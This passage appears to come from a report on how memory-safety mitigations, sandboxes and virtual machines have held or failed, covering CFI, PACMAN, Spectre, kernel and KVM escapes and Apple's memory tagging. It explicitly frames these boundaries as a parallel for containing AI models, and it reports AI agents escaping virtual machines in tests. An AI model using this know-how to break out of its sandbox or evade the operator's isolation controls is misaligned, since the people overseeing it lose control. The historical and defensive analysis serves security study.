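The paper's main result is that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six cases. Apache is the exception because the bug studied no longer gave an attacker control of memory once CFI was on. For Xpdf and MySQL, the researchers could not reproduce the public exploit and had to assume that control. The evidence that a real bug gives an attacker enough power under perfect CFI therefore comes from the other three programs.

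Much of the difference comes from what each program normally does. In nginx, a parent process can start other programs, but the child processes that handle visitors have no permitted path to the code that does so. With a shadow stack, an attacker who controls a child cannot reach that code, but can still make the child send back the contents of its memory. smbclient is designed to carry out commands on a file server, so an attacker can do the same damage through its normal paths. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI gave such programs essentially no protection.

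### Shadow stacks in hardware and CFI in use

A shadow stack has to be somewhere the attacker cannot write. The LLVM compiler project's version for Arm processors only hides it at a secret address, so an information leak can defeat it. Intel built a stronger version into its processors from the 11th generation, which went on sale in 2020. Each call saves the return address on both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, and each return compares the two copies. Ordinary write instructions cannot change the shadow stack's pages, even if the attacker knows their address. Becker and colleagues note that most existing programs can use Intel's version without recompilation.

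In 2005, Abadi and colleagues thought hardware support for CFI was unrealistic in the near future. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology also covers indirect calls and jumps. According to *CVA6-CFI* (2026), the processor raises an error unless such a transfer lands on a special marker instruction. This is fast, but any of these transfers can land on any marker, so the policy is again coarse.

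Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, can apply the stricter policy of matching types. Google uses it in Chrome and, since 2017, in parts of Android. Becker and colleagues examined more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images to find out how much of a phone Clang's CFI protects. The table shows the share of files that had it in some of those images.

| System image | Programs with CFI | Libraries with CFI |
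|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S20, February 2020 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20, July 2023 | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Google Pixel 7 | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| Xiaomi 13 | 47.9% | 65.2% |

Even these shares overstate the protection, because Clang's scheme lets any indirect call enter an unprotected library, and every program they examined depended on at least one. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) recounts how adding Rust code to a C program with CFI can open a similar gap. The kernels of the Pixel 7, Xiaomi 13 and Galaxy S22 did have CFI. On Windows, only 2.6 per cent of files lacked protection, but most of the rest had the coarse kind. Ordinary programs therefore rarely had both broad coverage and a strict policy.

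Compatibility is one reason. In *ConFIRM*, Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019) estimated that of the code features most likely to cause trouble, existing CFI methods handled 47 per cent incompletely or with weakened checks. Linux still lagged behind Android and Windows in adopting CFI in August 2025, according to *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* (2025). That December, *CFIghter* (2025) presented a way to automate turning CFI on in older C and C++ software.

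### Signed pointers

Pointer authentication detects a changed pointer instead of checking where it leads. Arm added it to its processor architecture in 2016, and Apple adopted it in 2018. A pointer on these processors has 64 bits, but an address does not need all of them, so the processor stores a short cryptographic check value in some of the spare bits. It computes this value from the address, a secret key and a second number that ties the pointer to one use. Before the program follows the pointer, the processor recomputes the value. If an attacker has changed the address without supplying the right value, the program crashes.

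The signing keys are in processor registers that ordinary programs cannot read, so leaking memory does not reveal them. But an attacker may be able to copy a pointer the program has already signed. A common scheme ties each signed return address to the current stack position. Different functions can run at the same stack position, so an attacker can sometimes replace one signed return address with another. For this reason, Becker and colleagues rate the scheme below a hardware shadow stack.

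The check value is also short, usually no more than 16 bits. That gives at most 65,536 possibilities, the same as the number of library positions that Shacham and colleagues searched in 2004. Pointer authentication was safer than randomizing library positions because a wrong guess crashes the program, or the whole machine if the pointer belongs to the kernel. *PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022) showed how to guess on Apple's M1 processor without causing a crash.

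PACMAN relies on speculative execution. When a processor reaches a branch whose outcome it has not yet computed, it predicts the outcome, continues working and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. PACMAN makes the processor test a guessed check value during work that it will later discard. If the guess is right, the processor briefly uses the pointer, which disturbs a small store of recent address translations in a way the attacker can detect. A wrong guess causes no crash because the processor discards the error too, so the attacker can try every value until one works.

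PACMAN found the right check value for a chosen pointer without recovering the secret key or breaking the cryptography. It showed that a value this short stays secret only while wrong guesses are penalized. The attack worked against the kernel from an ordinary process. According to MIT CSAIL's *The PACMAN Attack*, the researchers experimented over a network on a machine in another room, and they could already run unprivileged code on that machine.

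An attacker also needs an existing memory error in the kernel. For the demonstration, the team added an artificial one, along with the kind of code sequence the attack exploits. They say an attacker could find both in Apple's unmodified kernel. They knew of no real attacks that had used the method, but it leaves no logs.

The team had reported its findings to Apple in 2021. Apple said in June 2022 that the problem posed no immediate risk to users and could not get past its operating system's protections on its own. The researchers also describe PACMAN as a technique for exploiting an existing bug. But pointer authentication was meant to add protection when such a bug exists, and PACMAN can bypass that protection. Software updates can fix the bugs, but not the hardware behaviour behind the attack.

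By September 2022, Arm had found that nine of its own processor designs, including the Neoverse N2, were vulnerable too. Marvell's *Security Advisory* (2022) confirmed that the company's chips with that core were susceptible. On its security pages, Arm lists PACMAN as an "update" rather than a "bulletin", which is the category it uses for vulnerabilities in its own products. It also offers software developers an alternative instruction sequence for checking pointers.

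### Attacks on data alone

CFI and pointer authentication for code pointers both leave most of a program's data unprotected. In *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches*, Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues retell an example that Chen and colleagues published in 2005, the year of the original CFI paper. A memory error in a remote login server lets an attacker change the variable that records whether the user has given a valid password. The server then opens a session as it would for a legitimate user.

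A perfect control-flow graph has to permit that path, because legitimate users need it. A shadow stack doesn't help either, since every function returns to its caller. Abadi and colleagues had acknowledged that CFI would not stop exploits that stay within the graph.

For some years, such attacks seemed to depend on finding a convenient variable. In 2016 Hu and colleagues showed that these attacks could perform any computation, using a technique called data-oriented programming. It relies on small operations that a program constantly performs, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. The attacker uses a memory error to change the data these operations act on and a loop to repeat them, so that they serve as the instructions of a new program. In their demonstration on the file server ProFTPD, the attack used only operations that the server's own code could legitimately reach, so it passed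 every CFI check.

General computation in this sense does not give an attacker unlimited access to the machine. The attacker can process any data in the program's memory, but can affect files, networks or other programs only through actions that the program's permitted paths allow. Carlini and colleagues similarly distinguish code execution confined to a program's memory from the ability to make arbitrary system calls. Their results for Xpdf and MySQL suggest that CFI with a shadow stack may still prevent arbitrary system calls after it has failed to prevent confined code execution. That failure is a serious limit for an operator who wants to prevent unsanctioned computation, and not only its effects on other systems.

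Data-oriented programming is also hard to carry out. Cheng and colleagues report that attackers still have to do much of the work by hand, although researchers have automated parts of it. When the team reproduced the ProFTPD attack, the program took only permitted branches, but in unusual combinations and at unusual frequencies. A monitor might detect such patterns, but the team calls this result preliminary, and an attack that changes a single variable may not produce them. Preventing these attacks reliably requires protecting the data itself, through memory safety or checks on which parts of a program may write which data.

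### What these defences removed

CFI still blocks some attacks. Where a hardware shadow stack is on, an attacker can no longer run a return-oriented program just by overwriting return addresses. A later technique used fake C++ objects to call a series of real functions, and it worked against coarse policies, but policies that match types block it. CFI also prevents jumps into the middle of a function, so an attacker cannot skip a security check just before a sensitive operation. Developers can therefore build other protections inside a program on top of CFI.

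Úlfar Erlingsson, one of the original CFI authors, builds a broader case on such gains in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025). He accepts that attackers will still be able to change what a program does, but argues that defenders can prevent nearly all remote attacks that take complete control of it. His plan combines CFI with a protected stack, memory divided so that an error in one kind of object rarely reaches another, and pointers that are hard to forge. Companies already use each of these at scale, but seldom all together.

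His main evidence comes from Apple, which has deployed such defences since 2019. He writes that remote attacks on Apple's client software have since become significantly rarer and that their market price has risen sharply. A higher price suggests the attacks have become harder to produce, though demand also affects the price. Apple used several defences together, so we cannot tell from the trend how much CFI contributed.

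In 2025, *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* reported that memory corruption took the top three places in a ranking of the weaknesses attackers are known to exploit. The ranking covers software with and without CFI, so it does not contradict Erlingsson's claim about programs that have all four protections.

Erlingsson concedes that his plan may fail for software that contains a general execution engine, such as a JavaScript interpreter. An attacker could corrupt the script that the interpreter reads, and the interpreter would carry out the attacker's instructions along its normal execution paths. He treats sandboxes and virtual machines, which confine software that may misbehave, as a separate and complementary protection.

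## 1993 to 2026: sandboxes and virtual machines

The defences described so far are meant to stop an attacker from running code. Sandboxes and virtual machines are built on the assumption that hostile code is already running, and they limit what it can reach. An operator who lets an AI model write and run programs has to make the same assumption, so isolation is the closest historical parallel to containing a model.

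In 1973 Butler Lampson called this task the confinement problem. He warned that a confined program could send information out through effects not meant for communication, such as how heavily it loads the machine. Most later sandboxes left such channels open, which became a serious weakness in 2018.

### Isolation inside one process

A program can isolate untrusted code by running it as a separate process. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard, 2025) explains that this adds a lot of overhead when only one library needs to be isolated, because separate processes need a slow and complicated way to exchange data. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues proposed an alternative called software fault isolation, which gives the library its own range of addresses inside the main program's process and adds instructions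 that keep the library's writes and jumps within that range.

Suppose the library owns addresses 7000 to 7999. Before each write, an added instruction changes the first digit of the address to 7. A write to 7512 is unaffected. A write aimed at the main program's data at 3512 goes to 7512 instead, so the library can damage only its own memory. An attacker might try to skip the added instruction by jumping straight to the write. The 1993 design guards against this by making every such write use a reserved register that only ever holds adjusted addresses.

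Google's Native Client, released in December 2008, used this approach to run compiled programs from websites. A small verifier checked each program before it ran and rejected any that broke the rules. Users had to trust the verifier and the functions the program could call, but they didn't have to trust the compiler.

In March 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien escaped from Native Client using Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in the rows beside it. The flipped bits changed instructions that the verifier had already approved. The verifier had worked correctly, but its designers had assumed that memory keeps the values written to it.

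Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a format for compiled code that browsers check and confine in a similar way. Bars and colleagues call WebAssembly one of the most widely used forms of software fault isolation. Firefox uses it to isolate libraries that read fonts and XML files.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

Chrome, which Google released in September 2008, interprets web pages in processes with very few rights. Such a process can get a file or a network connection only through the main browser process. An attacker who takes over one of these restricted processes needs a second flaw, in the main browser process or the kernel, to reach the rest of the computer.

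Limiting the system calls a process can make reduces the amount of kernel code it can attack. Linux gained a filter called seccomp in 2005, which at first allowed a process only four system calls. Since 2012, developers have been able to write their own filters. A filter can check which call a process makes and the numbers it passes, but it cannot follow a pointer to check, for example, a file name. The kernel code behind each permitted call still runs with full privileges.

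Containers, which Docker made popular from 2013, combine such filters with a separate view of files, processes and networks. All the containers on a machine share one Linux kernel, so a flaw in it can let code escape from any of them. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has more than 30 million lines of C, though any one machine runs only part of that.

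Google's gVisor, released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself, and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Ethan Young and colleagues found in 2019 that, with this extra layer, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and opening a file could take 216 times as long.

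A virtual machine gives the code a whole simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor runs the virtual machine, and a companion program imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Amazon's Firecracker, a companion program released in 2018, imitates only a handful of devices. Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon wrote in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, had more than 1.4 million. Firecracker is written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, but one was still found in 2019.

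Firecracker relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. The hosting company Vercel uses Firecracker to run code from its customers' AI agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, each Vercel sandbox has a container inside the virtual machine, but the company treats only the virtual machine as the security boundary.

| Kind of isolation | Boundary | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
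| Software fault isolation | Checks in the untrusted code | The verifier, the functions the code may call, and the hardware |
| Browser process sandbox | Messages to the main browser process, and system calls | The main browser process and the kernel |
| Container | System calls | The shared kernel and the container software |
| gVisor | System calls to a second kernel | gVisor, and the host kernel code it can reach |
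| Virtual machine | Simulated hardware | The hypervisor, the device software and the host kernel |

The lower rows also depend on the processor, as the first does.

### Escapes from browsers

Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that began in 2007, pays for working exploits against current software. Nobody broke Chrome there between 2009 and 2011. In May 2011 the French company VUPEN released a video of an escape from Chrome's sandbox but gave no details, and Google engineers blamed the Flash plug-in that came with the browser. VUPEN broke Chrome at the contest in March 2012. At a Google event the same week, Sergey Glazunov and a researcher using the name Pinkie Pie each earned $60,000 for a complete exploit. By then, Chrome's sandbox had been in use for three and a half years.

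By 2026 Google was offering up to $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit, according to SecurityWeek. The fourfold rise suggests that these exploits have become harder to make, though Google also has to compete with other buyers. Individual bugs are still plentiful. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 security fixes in one July release. In all of 2024, Google received 337 valid reports of Chrome bugs from outside researchers, not counting bugs its own staff found (Google, 2025). In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026), Google's security team attributes a recent increase to AI models that are better at finding bugs.

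Contest totals have stayed high:

| Contest | Previously unknown flaws | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024 | 29 | $1,132,500 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 | 29 | $1,078,750 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 |

The 2024 figures come from *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024), and the others come from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Results* (securitypointbreak, 2026). The figures include many products that are not sandboxes. One winning entry in 2026 escaped a Microsoft sandbox with four logic bugs (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results*, 2026). Logic bugs do not involve memory errors, so the mitigations in earlier sections do not apply to them.

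Success rates at these events mainly measure how reliable the finished exploits are, because entrants usually prepare an exploit for months and turn up only if it works. CyberMaterial's *Zeroday Cloud Awards Big Bug Bounty* reports that 85 per cent of 13 attempts at a contest for cloud software succeeded, including an escape from a container through the Linux kernel.

### Escapes from virtual machines

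In 2007 Tavis Ormandy tested several virtual machine products with random input and found flaws in all of them. Two years later Kostya Kortchinsky showed how to escape from a VMware virtual machine through its simulated graphics card. In May 2015 Jason Geffner disclosed VENOM, a flaw present since 2004 in QEMU's simulated floppy disk controller. The faulty code stayed reachable even if an administrator disabled the floppy drive. In 2017 two teams achieved the first virtual machine escapes at Pwn2Own, and one of them started from a web page opened in a browser inside the virtual machine.

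These escapes went through simulated devices or software that supports them. Several of those in 2026 went through the Linux kernel. In July, Hyunwoo Kim published Januscape, a flaw that lets code in a virtual machine corrupt the host kernel's memory. Paganini's *Januscape* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented KVM escape to work on both Intel and AMD processors. The flaw had been in KVM since August 2010. Kim submitted it to kvmCTF, a Google programme that pays up to $250,000 for a full escape, and received the maximum, according to TagTeam's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known real attacks, though a public demonstration existed.

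Another KVM flaw, Zapscape, allowed code to run on the host. According to GajShield's *New Zapscape KVM Flaw Could Let Privileged L1 Guest Code Escape*, the flaw affects only hosts that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines.

Vercel opened a bounty programme for its sandbox in August 2026, with a pool of $1 million. On 3 October its chief executive confirmed that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had reported a previously unknown KVM flaw through the programme. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) gives the payment as $50,000, the programme's maximum for one report. Antipov's *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (2026) reports that Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month earlier. In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported an escape from Firecracker that used a flaw in the Linux kernel's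 networking code to gain full control of the host. The October and November demonstrations may involve the same flaw, so they should not count as two independent failures.

### Google's kernelCTF programme

The fullest public record of attacks on containers comes from Google, which in 2020 began paying researchers to break into a test system that ran containers on Linux. Every successful attack before Google added its own experimental mitigations in 2022 escaped from a container through a kernel flaw, according to Packet Storm's *Google wants to make Linux kernel flaws harder to exploit*.

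Google (2022) reported nine submissions and more than $175,000 in payments over three months. By June 2023 the programme had received 42 submissions and paid $1.8 million (Google, 2023), or about $43,000 per submission. Google then renamed it kernelCTF and shifted its focus to the latest stable kernel.

One kernel feature, io_uring, accounted for much of the total. Programs can use it to queue many file and network operations in memory they share with the kernel, without a separate system call for each. This is fast, but it exposed a large amount of new code, and a seccomp filter cannot check the individual operations. In the year to June 2023, 60 per cent of submissions exploited io_uring, as did all those that got past Google's experimental mitigations. Google restricted io_uring in its own products and said it was safe only for trusted components.

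The number of submissions does not measure how many exploitable flaws exist. Google's kernelCTF rewards only the first exploit for each version of its main test kernel, and a new version appears every two to four weeks. That allows about 13 to 26 such awards a year, however many exploits researchers have. In May 2025 the winning team submitted its entry less than four seconds after a new round opened, and it would hardly have needed to hurry if working exploits were rare.

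*Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, October 2026) reported that a team at Seoul National University won $92,337 for Bad Epoll, an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control. The sum matches a base reward of $21,337, plus $10,000 for working at least 90 per cent of the time, $20,000 for avoiding an often-abused kernel feature, $20,000 for using a previously unknown flaw, and $21,000 for also breaking the kernel Google uses on its servers. Bajaj and colleagues won $10,000 for a different flaw, which they found with AI assistance. Google's continuous automated testing of the kernel had missed it for more than four years.

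### Spectre

On 3 January 2018 Jann Horn, Paul Kocher and other researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that lets a program on most modern processors learn the contents of memory that a check stops it from reading. Until then, designers had assumed that such a check kept the contents secret.

Like the PACMAN attack on signed pointers, Spectre uses speculative execution, in this case the work a processor does while it wrongly assumes that a check will pass. The processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can detect those traces by timing later reads, and work out secret data from them. Lampson had warned about channels of this kind.

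Spectre affected many isolation boundaries at once because they all depend on the same processors. It was worst for isolation inside a single process, where only software checks separate trusted and untrusted data. Kocher and colleagues showed that JavaScript could read memory elsewhere in its browser process. Variants of Spectre also let processes read kernel memory and virtual machines read their hosts' memory.

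Within days, Mozilla and Google reduced the precision of the timers available to web pages and withdrew a form of shared memory that scripts could use to build a more precise timer. These changes slowed the attack, which depended on precise timing, but did not remove the leak. By July 2018, Google had extended Site Isolation, which puts different websites in different processes, to 99 per cent of desktop Chrome users. A script could still read the memory of its own process, but that memory no longer held another site's passwords. Site Isolation increased memory use by 10 to 13 per cent.

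In 2019 Ross McIlroy and colleagues at Google concluded that no known software method could fully prevent such leaks inside one process on existing hardware. In 2021 Google published a demonstration web page that read about a kilobyte of memory a second in Chrome.

Cloud providers installed new processor microcode, recompiled hypervisors and kernels to limit speculation, and changed how customers shared processors. Many processor cores can run two streams of instructions at once, and the streams share parts of the core that can leak data. Agache and colleagues recommended turning this feature off on machines that run Firecracker. New variants kept appearing, and in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich showed a virtual machine reading the memory of its host's QEMU process at 32 bytes a second on an AMD processor.

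Spectre can only read memory, so it does not by itself let confined code run anywhere else. But it can reveal passwords and the random addresses ASLR depends on, which may help an attacker break out.

### The V8 heap sandbox

Google designed a newer layer inside Chrome on the assumption that attackers can read memory they should not have access to. The developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, found that all the Chrome exploits attackers used between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a process that handles web pages, and that 60 per cent of them began in V8.

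V8's bugs are hard to prevent with a memory-safe language. A logic mistake in a just-in-time compiler can make it leave out a check that the page needs, so the code it produces has a memory error even if the compiler itself has none. The V8 developers estimated that removing just-in-time compilers and rewriting the rest of V8 in a memory-safe language would make demanding programs 1.5 to 10 or more times slower.

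The heap sandbox is designed on the assumption that attackers will corrupt V8's memory, and is meant to confine the damage to that memory. It reserves a one-terabyte range of addresses for most JavaScript objects. Objects inside that range refer to each other by 40-bit distances from its start. A 40-bit number can only count up to one terabyte, so whatever distance an attacker writes, the result is still inside the range, as with the addresses from 7000 to 7999 in the earlier example. To refer to something outside the range, an object uses an entry number in a table that the attacker cannot change. The developers measured a slowdown of about 1 per cent or less.

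Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* states that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox's memory range at any time, and can probably read memory outside it through hardware side channels such as Spectre. The sandbox only tries to prevent harmful writes outside the range. Because this rule is clear, a tester can be given control over the memory inside and test the boundary without first finding a bug in V8.

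The remaining risk is in trusted code that reads data from the sandbox. Trusted code might read one number from the sandbox to decide how many items to make space for, then read a second to decide how many to copy. If an attacker makes the second number larger than the first, the copy runs past the end of the space. Bars and colleagues searched for such mistakes by altering values as trusted code read them. They found 19 security bugs that let an attacker past the sandbox, and Google fixed them. The V8 developers found it encouraging that most such flaws are simple memory errors, which ordinary defences can catch.

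The V8 sandbox left its experimental stage in 2024 with Chrome 123, a release the V8 developers described as a kind of beta. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* dates the first rewards for bypassing the sandbox to 4 April that year. In 2025 Google still described it as on the way to becoming a security boundary. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes adding it to the existing protections around customers' code. AI systems have since bypassed it too. In tests reported in Lee and Brumley's *EXPLOITBENCH* (2026), one of them achieved code execution with 18 of 41 known V8 bugs.

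### A proved kernel

Most of these boundaries depend on a large kernel that nobody can show to be free of exploitable flaws. seL4, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented in 2009, has the strongest assurance of any kernel. It is a microkernel, so it does only the most basic jobs and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary processes. It had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language.

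The team wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code never does anything else. The proof rules out buffer overflows and uses of freed memory in that code. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on methods and tools. Testing had found 16 defects before the team began verifying the C code, and the verification found another 144.

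A specification can permit something harmful, so researchers later used proofs to check what seL4's specification implied. By 2013 they had shown that seL4, when suitably configured, prevents processes from reading or changing data they have no right to. Another proof covered the compiled program on Arm processors, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. It covered only one processor core. Devices that can write directly to memory need separate control, because they could otherwise overwrite the kernel. The proofs about reading data don't cover timing, so they don't rule out Spectre. Rowhammer breaks the assumption that the hardware is correct.

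seL4 has had some practical testing. In a US defence research programme, professional attackers received control of a Linux virtual machine on board an unmanned Boeing helicopter. They could not use it to reach the flight-critical software, which seL4 kept separate.

### Whether smaller boundaries hold longer

Several cases suggest that removing features leaves fewer ways to escape. VENOM was in a floppy disk controller that few cloud customers needed, Zapscape requires an optional feature, and most of one year's kernel exploits used io_uring. Google's reward for an exploit of its server kernel was $21,000 if it avoided both io_uring and user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary users access to more kernel code, and $10,500 if it used either. The difference reflects Google's informed judgement that exploits are harder without these features, not a measurement of difficulty.

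Firecracker is a less clear case. It had been in use for almost eight years before the escapes of October and November 2026, which exploited the host's Linux kernel, not Firecracker's own much smaller code base. Comparisons of sandboxes by size should therefore count everything in the trusted computing base, including the host kernel.

A long time without a known escape is also weak evidence that a system is secure. Januscape went unnoticed for almost 16 years in code that major cloud providers used every day, and Firecracker passed a test a month before another researcher found a way out. Popular systems attract more attackers and larger rewards, so a less popular one can look stronger only because fewer people have examined it. This applies to seL4 too, although its proof is a reason for confidence that does not depend on how many people have attacked it.

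A fair comparison would test boundaries of different sizes against the same attackers, with the same time and money. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar test, in which AI agents had more trouble with Firecracker than with conventional virtual machines, though Firecracker still had weaknesses. Firecracker also differs from those machines in age and programming language, so the result would not isolate the effect of size.

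Size matters less if the operator leaves another way out. When Vercel announced its bounty, it wrote that agents need only "one network path the security model failed to account for". It cited recent incidents in which code escaped containment without crossing a virtual machine's boundary. Vercel therefore asked researchers to attack its network controls as well as Firecracker.

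## 2010 to 2026: memory tagging and capability hardware

Control-flow integrity, signed pointers and sandboxes limit what an attacker can do after a program has misused a pointer. Two kinds of hardware are designed to stop the misuse itself by checking a pointer every time the program reads or writes memory through it. Memory tagging compares a small label on the pointer with one on the memory, and phones have offered it since 2023. Capability hardware restricts each pointer to an exact range of memory. The best-known design, CHERI, dates from 2010 and still has few users. Companies can apply both kinds to existing C and C++ programs, whereas moving to Rust means rewriting code.

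### How memory tagging works

Oracle began selling server processors with a form of memory tagging in 2015. Arm published its own version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2019. *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a September 2025 post by Apple's security engineers, says Arm designed MTE as a tool for finding memory errors.

When a program requests memory, the allocator (the software that hands memory out) picks a four-bit tag. The processor stores this tag for each 16-byte block of that memory, and the allocator puts the same four bits into an unused part of the pointer. At each read or write through the pointer, the processor compares the two tags. If they differ, it raises a fault and the operating system can stop the program. After the program frees the memory, the allocator gives it a new tag, so an old pointer to it should no longer match.

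A four-bit tag has only 16 possible values. If the allocator chooses tags at random, a stray pointer has the right tag by chance 1 time in 16. An attack that needs *k* independent matches goes unnoticed with probability (1/16)ᵏ.

| Independent matches the attack needs | Chance that all go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 16, or 6.25% |
| 2 | 1 in 256, or 0.39% |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096, or 0.024% |
| 4 | 1 in 65,536, or 0.0015% |

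This holds only if the matches are independent. Once a stray pointer happens to match an object's tag, the attacker can keep using it on that object without further risk until the tag changes.

If an attacker sent 1,600 phones an exploit that must match one random tag, it would work on 100 on average and crash the targeted program on the other 1,500. Against a single phone that picks new tags after each crash, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts. One random tag is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying, but each failure may leave a crash log that helps the vendor find the bug.

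The allocator can also guarantee that an overflow from one object into the next causes a fault, by always giving neighbouring objects different tags. One method is to alternate odd and even tags. That leaves eight possible tags for each location in memory, so an old pointer matches the next object there 1 time in 8 instead of 1 in 16. The allocator can prevent that match by never giving a location the same tag twice in a row.

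Tagging never detects some other errors. Each tag covers 16 bytes, so the processor does not detect an overflow that stays within the object's last 16-byte block. It also does not detect an overflow from one field to another in the same object. If the airline's booking record is a single object, the name and the travel class have the same tag, so an overlong name can still change the class.

MTE can report a mismatch immediately (synchronously) or slightly later (asynchronously). The asynchronous mode is faster, but an attacker may be able to do damage before the program stops.

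### TikTag

Google's Pixel 8, released in October 2023, was the first phone that let users turn on MTE, through a developer setting that was off by default. Google later offered MTE to people who joined its programme for users at high risk of attack.

In June 2024 Juhee Kim and colleagues published TikTag, an attack that finds memory tags by guessing. Like PACMAN, it avoids a crash by making the processor test each guess during speculative execution. On the Pixel 8, a wrong guess changed what data ended up in the cache, and an attacker could detect the change. TikTag found the right tag more than 95 per cent of the time in under four seconds. The team demonstrated it against Chrome and the Linux kernel.

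An attacker using TikTag still needs a memory error, but can choose a moment when the tags match instead of hoping they do. The 1-in-16 calculation holds only if every wrong guess risks a crash, and TikTag removes that risk.

Arm replied that it had never expected tags to be secret from software in the same address space, so a leak did not violate the design. Chrome's developers took a similar view, because the V8 sandbox does not promise to keep memory contents or tags secret. Both answers fit MTE's origin as a debugging tool, but they give developers little reason to treat random tags as a strong defence against code already running on the device.

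Leaked tags do less damage when the protection does not depend on keeping them secret. If neighbouring objects always have different tags, an ordinary overflow into the next object fails even if the attacker knows both tags. For this reason, Floris Gorter and colleagues at VU Amsterdam proposed StickyTags in 2024, which gives memory a fixed pattern of tags. It blocks overflows up to a certain distance, but loses the protection that random tags give against pointers to freed memory.

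### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple decided that the original MTE was too weak to use as a defence and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022. In September 2025 Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which combines enhanced MTE with other protections, and turned it on in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 processes. Apple also includes it in its M5 processors for Macs.

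Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) builds on Apple's memory allocators, which already kept different types of object on different pages of memory. This makes it hard for an attacker to free one type of object and get a more useful type put in the same place. But a 16-kilobyte iPhone page can hold many small objects of similar types, and separating types by page doesn't stop errors between objects on the same page. Apple uses tags mainly for these small objects. Limiting tags this way also reduces the work of checking them, so Apple could use the synchronous mode exclusively. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no figure.

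The original MTE did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could use a stray pointer to reach that memory without matching any tag. In the enhanced version, accessing untagged memory from a tagged region requires that region's tag.

Apple also tries to keep the tags secret. A separate monitor protects them, and this protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the kernel. The allocators often reseed the random generator that picks the tags, to make them harder to predict. Apple also designed its processor to prevent tag values from influencing speculative execution, an influence that TikTag exploited on the Pixel.

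Spectre remained a problem because it can leak tags along with other data. Apple responded by limiting which types of data a Spectre attack can reach. It estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code for a better than 95 per cent chance of an exploit, unless one of them is related to the memory error in use. The estimate is for typical software and does not rule the attack out.

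An internal Apple team attacked MIE's design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototypes. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware makers had used against iPhones. A chain is a series of exploits in which each step gives the attacker what the next one needs. Apple reported that MIE blocked each of six real chains at several points, and that the team could not repair any of them by substituting new bugs.

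Apple's engineers recognised that old exploit chains were an easy test because their makers had not had to work around MIE. So they also picked recent bugs that seemed most likely to survive it and listed every way they could find to exploit them. The few effects that remained were too unreliable for a successful attack. Apple acknowledged that overflows inside a single object could survive, but called them extremely rare.

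The test shows that MIE breaks methods attackers were using. It is much weaker evidence about bugs nobody has found yet, and the people who judged the remaining effects too unreliable worked for Apple, which built MIE. Some outside evidence supports Apple. Elcomsoft sells software that extracts data from seized phones, and its *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's tool fails on A19 and M5 devices but works on older ones. The newer processors differ in other ways too, so MIE may not be the only reason.

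### The M5 exploit

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit that worked on a Mac with an M5 processor and MIE turned on in the kernel. The exploit combined two bugs in a data-only attack. It started from an ordinary user account on macOS 26.4.1, used only normal system calls, and ended with a command shell running as root.

Calif withheld the details while Apple worked on a fix. In July, Calif published *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, calling its work the first public bypass of MIE and reporting that Apple had fixed the bugs in macOS 26.6. Apple had earlier credited Calif with finding another kernel bug, fixed in macOS 26.5, but according to ironPeak that bug was not part of the bypass.

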